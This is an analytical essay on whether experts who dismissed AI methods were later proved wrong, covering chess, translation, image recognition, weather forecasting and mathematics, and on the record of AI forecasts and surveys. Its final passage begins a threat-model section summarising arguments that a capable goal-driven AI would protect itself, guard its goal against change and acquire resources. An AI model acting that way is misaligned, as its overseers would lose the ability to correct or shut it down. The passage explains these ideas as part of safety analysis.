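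So the two methods merged, with a language model finding the argument and translating it into a form Lean can check. Rute had called this combination "a nice symbiosis" in 2023, in the same message where he said language models were casting doubt on the need for formal proofs. Commelin's demand for formal verification has also held up, since Lean let mathematicians accept the Riemann proof within a day.

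Mathematics is a weaker example of expert dismissal than Rute's 99% estimate suggests. Rute had lowered that estimate, and Selsam had changed his mind, two and a half years before a language model reached gold.

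## How often did a dismissed method succeed?

Of the six cases, only chess and translation are clear examples of specialists dismissing the method that later succeeded. In the table, "clear" means that a specialist predicted that the method would fail, and a system relying mainly on it then reached the milestone. "Mixed" means that the doubts were milder or narrower, or that the successful system included something the doubters had asked for. "Weak" means that nobody is on record as dismissing the method, or that most of the field was already using it.

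| Milestone | Who dismissed the method, and when | Couldn't work, or wouldn't matter? | What won | Who disagreed beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-level chess, 1983 | Shannon, 1950; Berliner, 1973 | Couldn't work | Full-width search on special hardware | Slate and Atkin | Clear |
| Beating a top Go player, 2016 | Nobody on record | Neither | Tree search with neural networks | No dismissal to dispute | Weak |
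| Translation that rivals a professional's, 2025 | Bar-Hillel, 1960; a COLING reviewer, 1988; Wilks, 1993 | Both | Learning from text, first by counting and later with neural networks | Weaver, Nagao, the IBM group | Clear |
| Protein structure, 2020 | Unnamed critics of one design idea | Couldn't work | A neural network using related sequences and known structures | Most of the field | Weak |
| Language tasks such as the Winograd schemas, from 2019 | Chomsky, 1969; Marcus, 2020; Bender and Koller, 2020; LeCun, 2022 | Both | Next-word prediction, later with other training and tools | Sutskever | Mixed |
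| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Rute, mildly, by 2023 | Couldn't work | Language models writing prose proofs | Selsam, by 2023 | Mixed |

The verdict on chess depends on the milestone. Reaching master level is a clear case because Berliner had ruled it out for programs like Belle. Kasparov's defeat in 1997 is a "weak" case because by then nearly every strong program worked like Belle.

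The COLING reviewer dismissed counting words outright, about twelve years before the method took over translation research. Arguably, it never produced translations as good as a professional's, and Wilks was right about its limits, but the reviewer didn't predict that it would level off.

Language modelling is harder to judge. LeCun was wrong about the moving table, but that was one example, and he supported prediction as a method. Marcus was mostly describing the model he was testing, and today's systems do more than predict text.

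"Mixed" may be generous for mathematics. Rute put 80% on formal proofs, which left 20% for the alternative and hardly ruled it out. His earlier 99% estimate and Selsam's offer to resign are both reported from memory.

The experts AlphaGo proved wrong about Go had mostly misjudged when a program would beat the best players, and the programmers who neglected random playouts don't seem to have argued that the method couldn't work. Go's entry may be surprising, since AlphaGo's victory is famous as a defeat for expert opinion.

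### Image recognition

A better-known expert assessment of neural networks concerned image recognition. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analyzed a simple kind of network, the perceptron, which runs many small tests on an image, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. It answers yes if the total passes a threshold, and training adjusts the weights. They proved that if each test covers only a small patch of the image, no choice of weights lets the perceptron tell whether a figure is in one piece.

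The proof needs only four long figures that differ at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both separates them again. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the first figure scores −1. Each change alone must raise the score above 0, so suppose each adds 2. No test covers both ends, so the two changes together add 4. The figure with both changes therefore scores 3, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as one piece.

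That result still stands. In the book's introduction, Minsky and Papert also claimed more loosely that perceptrons got worse quickly as tasks got harder, and that more size and running time usually didn't help much. Elsewhere in the book they judged possible extensions of the perceptron "sterile". These remarks have held up poorly, although in the same introduction they said they did not oppose machines that learn. They argued that fast learning requires a good deal of structure to begin with.

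In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert wrote that people had read *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, as proof that neural networks were dead, when the two had shown much less. He admitted that he had felt some hostility at the time. He also described a newer network that had learned to tell whether two binary inputs differ, which no one-layer perceptron can do. It took 2,232 rounds of training to master the four possible cases, so believers and doubters could both claim it as evidence. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy, attributes the official reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, though individual researchers interpreted the debate in various ways.

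The result that changed most minds came from an annual contest that began in 2010. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. A photograph labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so each program could give five answers per photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (2014)* defines the error rate as the share of test images for which none of the five answers matches the label.

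| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Older methods | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Older methods | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters. Five of its layers were convolutional, meaning they look for the same small patterns all over the image. Minsky and Papert had thought this sort of built-in structure necessary.

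*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such networks until 2012. All three were recalling a dispute in which they had been proved right, so the entry lists are better evidence. Nobody entered a deep network in the first two years, one team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly everyone did. Vision researchers had clearly neglected the method, but the famous argument against it was about a much simpler machine, so this case is mixed too.

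### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters already had a method that worked, the physical model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly solves equations for how air and heat move between them. It needs an estimate of the current weather everywhere, which forecasters make by combining observations with the previous forecast, a step called data assimilation. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later.

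Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, asked whether a network could take over the whole process, from raw observations to finished forecast. They found this "not inconceivable", but thought it would take "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Other meteorologists had stronger doubts. Schultz and colleagues complained that some had dismissed all neural networks after trying very simple ones. Even researchers building learned models expected slow progress. In 2020, a group at the Technical University of Munich reported that its network could match a physical model at a coarse resolution, but that improving it with the available data would be "very difficult".

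The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model is among the world's best, put a learned model into daily use in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. A year later, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reported that the learned model's errors were 5 to 15% lower than the physical model's for most variables. But the learned model tends to underestimate how strong tropical cyclones will get, and ECMWF still relies on the physical model for fine detail.

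Many meteorologists expected learned models to fail on record-breaking weather, which by definition is missing from the training data. An early 2026 study seemed to confirm this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes that result to the comparison used. Many learned models issue a single forecast that minimizes the average squared error. If a heatwave is equally likely to reach 35°C or 41°C, the best such forecast is 38°C, which misses a 40°C record even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

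Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles (sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes) for land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one learned ensemble. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but it still scored worse than the learned ensembles on other measures of extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the idea that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes. The physical method still does better in some cases. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) found that it gave better raw forecasts of wind speed at weather stations in the second half of 2025.

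Most learned models, including ECMWF's, still start from data assimilation, so they have replaced only the middle of the process. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that starts from raw observations. Earlier that year, an expert had called such systems "probably many years in the future". The model used about 8% of the observations available to physical models and beat the main American model on several variables. It was less accurate than ECMWF's model at short range, and it had trained partly on reconstructions of past weather produced by a physical model. Weather forecasting is another mixed case, because Schultz and colleagues set no date and asked about the whole process.

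### When the expected method won

Checkers went much as specialists expected. Programs had played it by search since the 1950s, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The team worked from both ends of the game:

1. Starting from finished games, its programs worked backward and stored the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions in all.
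2. Other programs searched forward from the opening until every line they needed had reached a stored position.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the search could skip most of them because, as in alpha-beta pruning, they could not change the result. The project to solve checkers took 18 years, on and off.

Poker is another case where the experts' preferred method worked. In 2015, Michael Bowling's group essentially solved a two-player form of the game with an improved version of a method that poker researchers had been developing since 2007. Protein structure and the 1997 chess match also belong on this list. It is already longer than the list of clear dismissals, though nobody has looked very hard for more cases, since they make dull stories.

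### The failures

Famous lists of expert errors leave out methods that specialists doubted and that failed, such as one-layer perceptrons and writing Bar-Hillel's "universal encyclopedia" by hand.

Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years on Cyc, a project to encode common sense as logical statements. He started it in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. His staff wrote the statements in the hope that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It grew to tens of millions of statements and found some commercial uses, but it never reached that point.

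Cyc used a method that was in favor at the time. Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists, were the commercial success of 1980s AI. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner about $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. He points out that the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial products, so it would be unfair to count every expert system as a failed attempt at general intelligence.

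Some leading researchers did have the larger hope. In 1988 Papert said that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, believed he was close to showing that all knowledge could be expressed as rules in a single kind of program. Dreyfus was right on this point. He had doubted since 1965 that such programs could reach general intelligence, and none has come near it.

Brain simulation is harder to classify. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, whose original goals included simulating an entire human brain on a supercomputer. Henry Markram, who led the project at first, had said in 2009 that this was possible within ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, partly because they thought the project's approach was too narrow. The project ended in 2023 with brain atlases and research software but no simulated human brain. The funders had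 favored the method and many specialists had not, so a tally could count it as a failure of either an endorsed method or a dismissed one.

### What a list of winners can't show

A list of milestones can contain more wins for dismissed methods than for favored ones even when a dismissed method is less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers propose 100 methods, of which specialists dismiss 90 and favor 10. If three of the dismissed methods and two of the favored ones succeed, the dismissed methods have more wins, but only about 3% of them succeeded, compared with 20% of the favored ones.

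| | Methods | Successes | Share of all successes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 90 | 3 | 60% | 3.3% |
| Favored | 10 | 2 | 40% | 20% |

Dismissed methods account for most of the successes only because there are so many of them. Each has one-sixth of a favored method's chance. The two percentages for dismissed methods are related by Bayes' rule:

chance of success if dismissed = share of successes that were dismissed × overall success rate ÷ share of methods dismissed

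In this example, that is 0.60 × 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.033. At most, the 0.60 can be read from a list of milestones, because the other two numbers depend on the failures. The same list could have come from very different odds. If specialists had dismissed only 15 methods and three had succeeded, dismissed and favored methods would have had the same 20% chance. If they had dismissed only ten and the same three had succeeded, dismissed methods would have had a 30% chance, compared with 20% for favored ones.

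The six cases can't supply even the 0.60, because they are famous partly for having surprised people.

There is also no natural way to count methods. Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with generally disappointing results. Those could count as a hundred failures, or as early work on one method, neural networks, that eventually succeeded. The count also depends on when it is made. In 2005, a fair-minded historian might have listed neural networks for recognizing photographs among the failures.

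### What would give a real rate

A useful sample would have to start before anyone knew the results:

1. On a fixed date, researchers list every method that anyone is seriously pursuing for a set of milestones.
2. Specialists give a probability that each method will reach its milestone by a stated year.
3. The organizers decide in advance what counts as success by that method, including how they will treat hybrids.
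4. They follow every method until the deadline, including those that people abandon.

No study seems to have measured how often dismissed AI methods succeeded, and the evidence on long-range forecasting in general isn't much better. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about whether it works rest on hand-picked examples of forecasts that look prescient or embarrassing. He looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found none that avoided serious problems. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate "reliable" was. A proper experiment would take more than ten years to produce its first results.

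Forecasters' accounts of their own records don't show how often dismissed methods succeeded. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists some of Ari Allyn-Feuer's past doubts that he thinks held up. In 2013 he wrote that the Hyperloop, a proposed train in a vacuum tube, would not work with air bearings, and the companies building it later abandoned them. In 2016 he wrote that self-driving cars that need no human backup would not be on or near the market by 2021. He counts that as correct, although Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service in part of Phoenix in October 2020. He says other predictions of his turned out badly but doesn't list them.

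Surveys partly correct for the reliance on famous remarks, since they include people who never said anything quotable. Muehlhauser reports in his 2016 study that 42% of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 thought human-level machines would take more than 50 years, although famous remarks from early AI researchers suggest that the field expected them within a generation. The 2022 survey of language researchers is more useful here because it covered methods, but it didn't include probabilities or deadlines short enough to score soon.

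The cases show that a specialist's dismissal of a method isn't conclusive, since Berliner's was well informed and still wrong. The success rate for dismissed methods could still be one in a hundred, or one in five. Specialists' doubts presumably carry some information, because some come with proofs, but we can't tell from these cases how much.

A more cautious rule would be to take a dismissed method seriously if a few respected specialists support it. Nearly every winning method in the table had such supporters, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the people who build a successful system almost always include a few who believe in it. Testing the rule would also require counting the methods that a devoted minority pursued without success, as happened with Cyc for almost forty years.

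## Why do experts misjudge methods?

The best-known explanation of why experts misjudge methods comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, and that these programs keep losing to general methods that use more computation.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's argument starts with the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it usually helps at first. But computers soon get much faster, and a simpler program that can use the extra speed overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks two kinds of technique, search and learning, can use additional computation almost without limit.

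Chess shows why the timescale matters. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. After three years, the length of a typical project, it buys nearly three times as much, which lets a chess program with perfectly ordered alpha-beta search look about half a move by one player further ahead. After twenty years it buys a thousand times as much, enough to look almost four such moves further ahead. Spending three years teaching a program about pawns may therefore be a sensible choice, even though programs that rely on more search may eventually beat it.

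Researchers could both build human knowledge into their programs and develop methods that rely on computation, but Sutton thinks they rarely do. Work on one takes time from the other, and people become psychologically committed to the approach they chose. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from additional computation.

Speech recognition is probably the best of Sutton's four examples, and translation, which he doesn't discuss, fits his argument about as well. His history of chess is too simple. He writes that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed by Deep Blue's search in 1997, but by then most strong programs had used full-width search for many years. He also writes that efforts to use human knowledge in Go "proved irrelevant, or worse", although AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat Lee Sedol. Protein structure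 prediction fits his argument worst, because AlphaFold 2's designers built a good deal of geometry and biology into the network.

### The critics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after it appeared. He agreed that Sutton had many good examples, but objected, as *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarizes it, that none of them is a case of pure search or learning. People had to design the networks and choose their structure, and those choices made the methods work.

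This is partly a disagreement about what counts as knowledge. Sutton accepts that vision networks build in convolution, and he wants designers to supply ways of finding patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Attention in translation fits his view, since the network learns which words matter. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates count against it, at least a little, because they rely on a fact about distances that the designers already knew.

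Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, questions Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, asking whether that means in five years, twenty or a hundred. He points out that Deep Blue scored positions with about 8,000 features, many based on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical to its win in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero running on 1997 hardware, though he admits he has no evidence.

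Nielsen thinks Sutton chose his examples from problems where methods based on human understanding do badly. Better algorithms have contributed far more than faster computers to factoring large whole numbers, and pocket calculators use hand-written methods rather than trained networks. Nielsen thinks that saying calculators aren't AI avoids the problem by reserving the term for tasks that hand-written methods do badly. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that deep learning was almost hopeless for some calculations in particle physics until researchers built in the relevant symmetries.

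Nielsen's point about timing seems right to me, and it limits what the lesson can explain. Betting on hand-written chess knowledge was "ultimately" wrong in both 1970 and 1995, but only someone who did so in 1995 should have known better.

### Does the lesson apply to language models?

Many people cite Sutton's essay in support of building ever larger language models, but Sutton himself isn't sure that language models are an example of its lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that they can grow only until they run out of human text. He expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the approach that loses in the lesson.

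Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods afterward, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the first approach. "Always" is too strong, since AlphaGo started from human games and DeepSeek's 2025 experiment started from a model trained on human text, and reinforcement learning improved both. A method that doesn't use human text may still do better, as AlphaGo Zero did without human games.

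Sutton also said he had not expected neural networks to be so good at language, because "language seemed different." So when he wrote the lesson in 2019, he didn't foresee what became its most famous example, if it is an example. Following the lesson means looking for methods that improve with computation, but there are usually several, and it doesn't identify which will win. Some people did use it well. Nielsen quotes Gwern Branwen's description of OpenAI as making a "startup-like bet" on scale. But Sutton calls the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

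### Explanations that don't depend on compute

Several experts seem to have judged a method by what it could do at the time, as Shannon did with full-width search, Wilks with three-word sequences, and Bender and Koller with GPT-2.

Faster computers alone would not have made all of these methods work, though. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences and 10²⁴ six-word ones, so nobody could collect enough text to count the longer sequences reliably. Neural networks avoided this problem by not counting sequences. Wilks was right about trigrams, Berliner was right that fixed-depth programs suffer from the horizon effect, and Minsky and Papert proved their theorem. Each argument was sound for the version of the method they examined. The mistake was to apply it, or let readers apply it, to any method that might be developed from that version.

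This doesn't explain Bar-Hillel's claim or LeCun's. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program would understand the box in the pen, so his claim didn't depend on the computers of 1960. LeCun applied his claim about the moving table even to a far larger future model.

Sutton also attributes some of the mistakes to researchers trying to make programs work the way they thought their own minds worked. Chess supports this best, since Shannon took masters' reports of their own thinking as a guide. The IBM speech group's confidence that grammar would beat trigrams supports it too. The terminology may also have encouraged this approach. Sutton recalls that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they drew on no human knowledge, and called methods that used such knowledge "strong".

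Misleading introspection doesn't explain all of these misjudgments. In Go, introspection was roughly right, since players said they relied on recognizing patterns and programs needed to do the same. Nobody predicts the weather or protein structure by introspection, so it can't explain doubts about those methods. In mathematics, specialists bet on formal proofs, although people write their own proofs in prose. Hubert Dreyfus argued largely from how people experience their own skills, and he was right that systems of explicit rules would not reach general intelligence.

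Professional investment in a rival method is the least flattering explanation and the hardest to test. Papert admitted to some hostility toward neural networks, and Wilks had spent years on building meaning into programs by hand. But people usually work on a method because they already believe in it, so a specialist's career may be a result of the opinion and not its cause. There are also some striking exceptions:

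- Berliner, after writing the best-argued dismissal of brute-force chess, built one of the strongest brute-force machines.
- Slate and Atkin threw out their own filter.
- Selsam created a contest for formal proofs and then declared formal proofs the underdog.
- The Munich weather researchers were pessimistic about improving their own method.

Investment probably does more to explain the opposite error, such as Lenat's long commitment to Cyc.

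*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites sociologists' prediction that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. The anonymous COLING reviewer fits this prediction, but Bar-Hillel does not, since nobody had been closer to machine translation.

Experts seem to misjudge methods most often because they treat a method as if it could never change. These cases alone don't fully test that explanation, because experts may reason the same way when their doubts turn out to be right, and methods that fail get much less attention. For example, someone who dismissed expert systems in 1985 because the existing ones were narrow and brittle was also judging a method by its current version, and was right.

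### Are results easier to forecast than methods?

If experts are bad at judging methods, perhaps they should forecast only what machines will be able to do. Muehlhauser argued in 2016 that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than methods over long periods, because people have stronger economic reasons to achieve a capability than to achieve it in a particular way. For example, it should be easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in 20 years than how the computer will be designed.

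The alternative, which he calls path-specific forecasting, is to list what current systems lack, such as hierarchical planning or long-term memory, and estimate how long each item will take. He hadn't seen anyone, himself included, do this with much more than gut feeling. This method also assumes that the list is right. A forecaster in 1990 might have listed a theory of grammar as a requirement for machine translation, but later systems worked without one.

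Chess forecasts have been both good and bad. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had much more data when he extrapolated from the improvement of chess programs in a 1990 book. He expected a computer to beat the best human by about the end of the century, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. But the winning method was already in use when Kurzweil made his forecast, so his success doesn't show that a trend can predict a result when nobody knows how to achieve it.

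Forecasting human-level AI from hardware alone is harder. In 2009 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that it would take 20 to 30 years for $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Muehlhauser puts very little weight on such estimates because guesses about the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He wrote that we have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while without knowing how to build a robot that can live like a honeybee.

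#### The early optimists

Simon said in the same 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

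Muehlhauser checked such quotations against their sources and found that some of the most famous are exaggerated. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains enough other errors to make his denial believable. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, which turned out to be too optimistic.

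These forecasts were mostly about results, and they were bad. Forecasting a capability instead of a method clearly isn't enough to make someone accurate.

#### Benchmarks

Recent errors have more often gone the other way. In mid-2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks a year later. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH of problems from high-school competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gives the results:

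| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than they did.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and said that if this continued, researchers would need better algorithms "rather than just scale". Google's Minerva, the system that reached 50%, was bigger than the models tested in the paper, but Google also trained it on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and used the most common of its many answers to each question. The prediction about method was therefore partly right, although the forecasters' estimate of the result was off by a factor of four.

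People can at least learn from forecasts like these, because forecasters can correct them faster than a claim such as "language models lack understanding". In 2022 Steinhardt published new ranges for MATH and MMLU scores in July 2023. The actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, respectively, both close to the middle.

The forecasts in a larger tournament on Metaculus were only slightly better than chance. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. A forecaster who treated every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. The tournament's combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of papers. The error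 on computing power counts against Muehlhauser's example, since he had picked computation as easy to predict. However, Prieto warns that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run simulations and have little to do with AI.

#### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers on the same milestones several times. In 2023, Scott Alexander graded two of her surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The years below are the researchers' median estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

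| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
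| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 answers looked excellent when Alexander graded them, with six milestones reached earlier than the median estimate and six later. The 2022 answers were very poor. Nine milestones came early and none late, and the researchers predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that a program had already reached in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the 2022 survey, passed five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away.

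Alexander suspects that the researchers weren't really forecasting, because in both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty. That happened to work in 2016. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every *occupation*, the answer was 2138.

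The 2016 estimate for mathematics turned out to be the least accurate. Alexander couldn't grade it in 2023, but AI systems have since proved results good enough for any journal, 40 years earlier than estimated. The laundry and video-game estimates were too early. The 2016 researchers generally expected too much from robots and game-playing programs and too little from programs that use language.

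A more recent survey, from 2025, asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems in September 2026.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, arguing that they treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. The record partly supports them, since researchers' answers changed by decades with the wording of the question, but we know this from the surveys themselves. A forecast with a date can also be publicly proven wrong, which is usually not possible with a description of a concern.

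Muehlhauser's advice is therefore more convincing as guidance on what to write down than as a claim about accuracy. Nobody seems to have properly compared forecasts of methods with forecasts of results, using the same people and the same deadlines. Where the two can be compared, forecasts of results aren't clearly more accurate. Jason Rute was less wrong about the method than other forecasters were about the result. He gave a 20% chance that prose proofs would come first at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the forecasters asked about a gold medal by 2025 gave it less than 9%. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and his had only two possible answers.

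### Can current methods reach general AI?

Many experts now doubt scaling as well. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

According to the association's report, AAAI (2025), 475 people answered the survey. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

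The statement is also vaguely worded. "Current AI approaches" could mean language models, or everything researchers were doing at the time, including reinforcement learning and tool use. The statement has no deadline, and people disagree about what AGI is. It is a claim of inability, but it would be hard to say what result would refute it. The same survey contains a more definite claim about method. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought reaching human-level reasoning would take at least 50% symbolic AI, techniques that use explicit rules and logic. It isn't obvious how to measure a percentage of a method, but a system with almost no symbolic parts that reasoned as well as people would prove them wrong.

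Yann LeCun made a narrower claim, that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). His main reason is that text contains too little information about the physical world, compared with what a child sees. This claim may never get a fair test, because developers no longer just scale up. If a system trained on text, images and millions of checked solutions reaches human level, he can correctly say that it wasn't only a scaled-up language model.

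#### What the measurements show

Two research groups' measurements of AI progress bear on these claims. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of that trend.

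These figures are strong evidence against the prediction that current approaches would stall in 2025 or 2026. Most of the AAAI respondents didn't make that prediction, or at least the survey didn't include a question about it. The figures also can't separate the effect of scale from that of better training and tools, so they don't test LeCun's claim. Both groups rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, the kind reinforcement learning suits best.

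#### The critics' reasons

Gary Marcus's claims about particular failures were testable. His broader claim, that AI needs explicit models of the world, would be refuted if a system without such models became reliably intelligent in all areas. Today's systems don't test this claim cleanly, because he can count the conventional programs they use as evidence for it.

François Chollet has been the clearest about what would change his mind, since he created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test his doubts. GPT-6 Astra's results on the third version rebut the claim that models like it cannot learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, at least for small games. The scores can't settle whether this amounts to general intelligence.

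Sutton gave Patel two main reasons for calling language models the wrong starting point. The first is that a language model has no goal. Sutton considers having goals the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Patel pointed out that a model trained to solve Olympiad problems seems to have the goal of solving them. Sutton granted that such a model has a goal "in some way", but thought mathematics was a special case, closer to calculation than to learning how the world works. This first reason is mostly a claim of insignificance, because if intelligence requires a goal by definition, no benchmark score can show that a system without one is intelligent.

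His second reason is that language models don't learn from what happens to them. He said they won't be surprised by an unexpected event or change because of it. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim that they can't do this at all, since a model has to try things in the games, see what happens and revise its guesses. Patel had made a similar point about models that notice a mistake partway through a mathematics problem and start again.

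But a model in use normally keeps the same parameters, so whatever it learns from a game lasts only as long as its notes do. Sutton's weaker claim, that this is no substitute for learning continually, could still be right. Researchers could test it by leaving a model in the same job for several months and seeing whether it improves as much as a new employee would.

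## What does the record mean for threat models?

A threat model is an explicit account, including its assumptions, of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Some of these assumptions are about how developers will build the system, and a threat model that relies on them can fail if a different method succeeds. Others would hold for any AI that is capable enough.

### Three ways AI could cause serious harm

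The oldest well-developed threat model involves a program that improves itself and maximizes a goal somebody wrote into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky was describing such programs by the early 2000s. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one its makers would find pointless.

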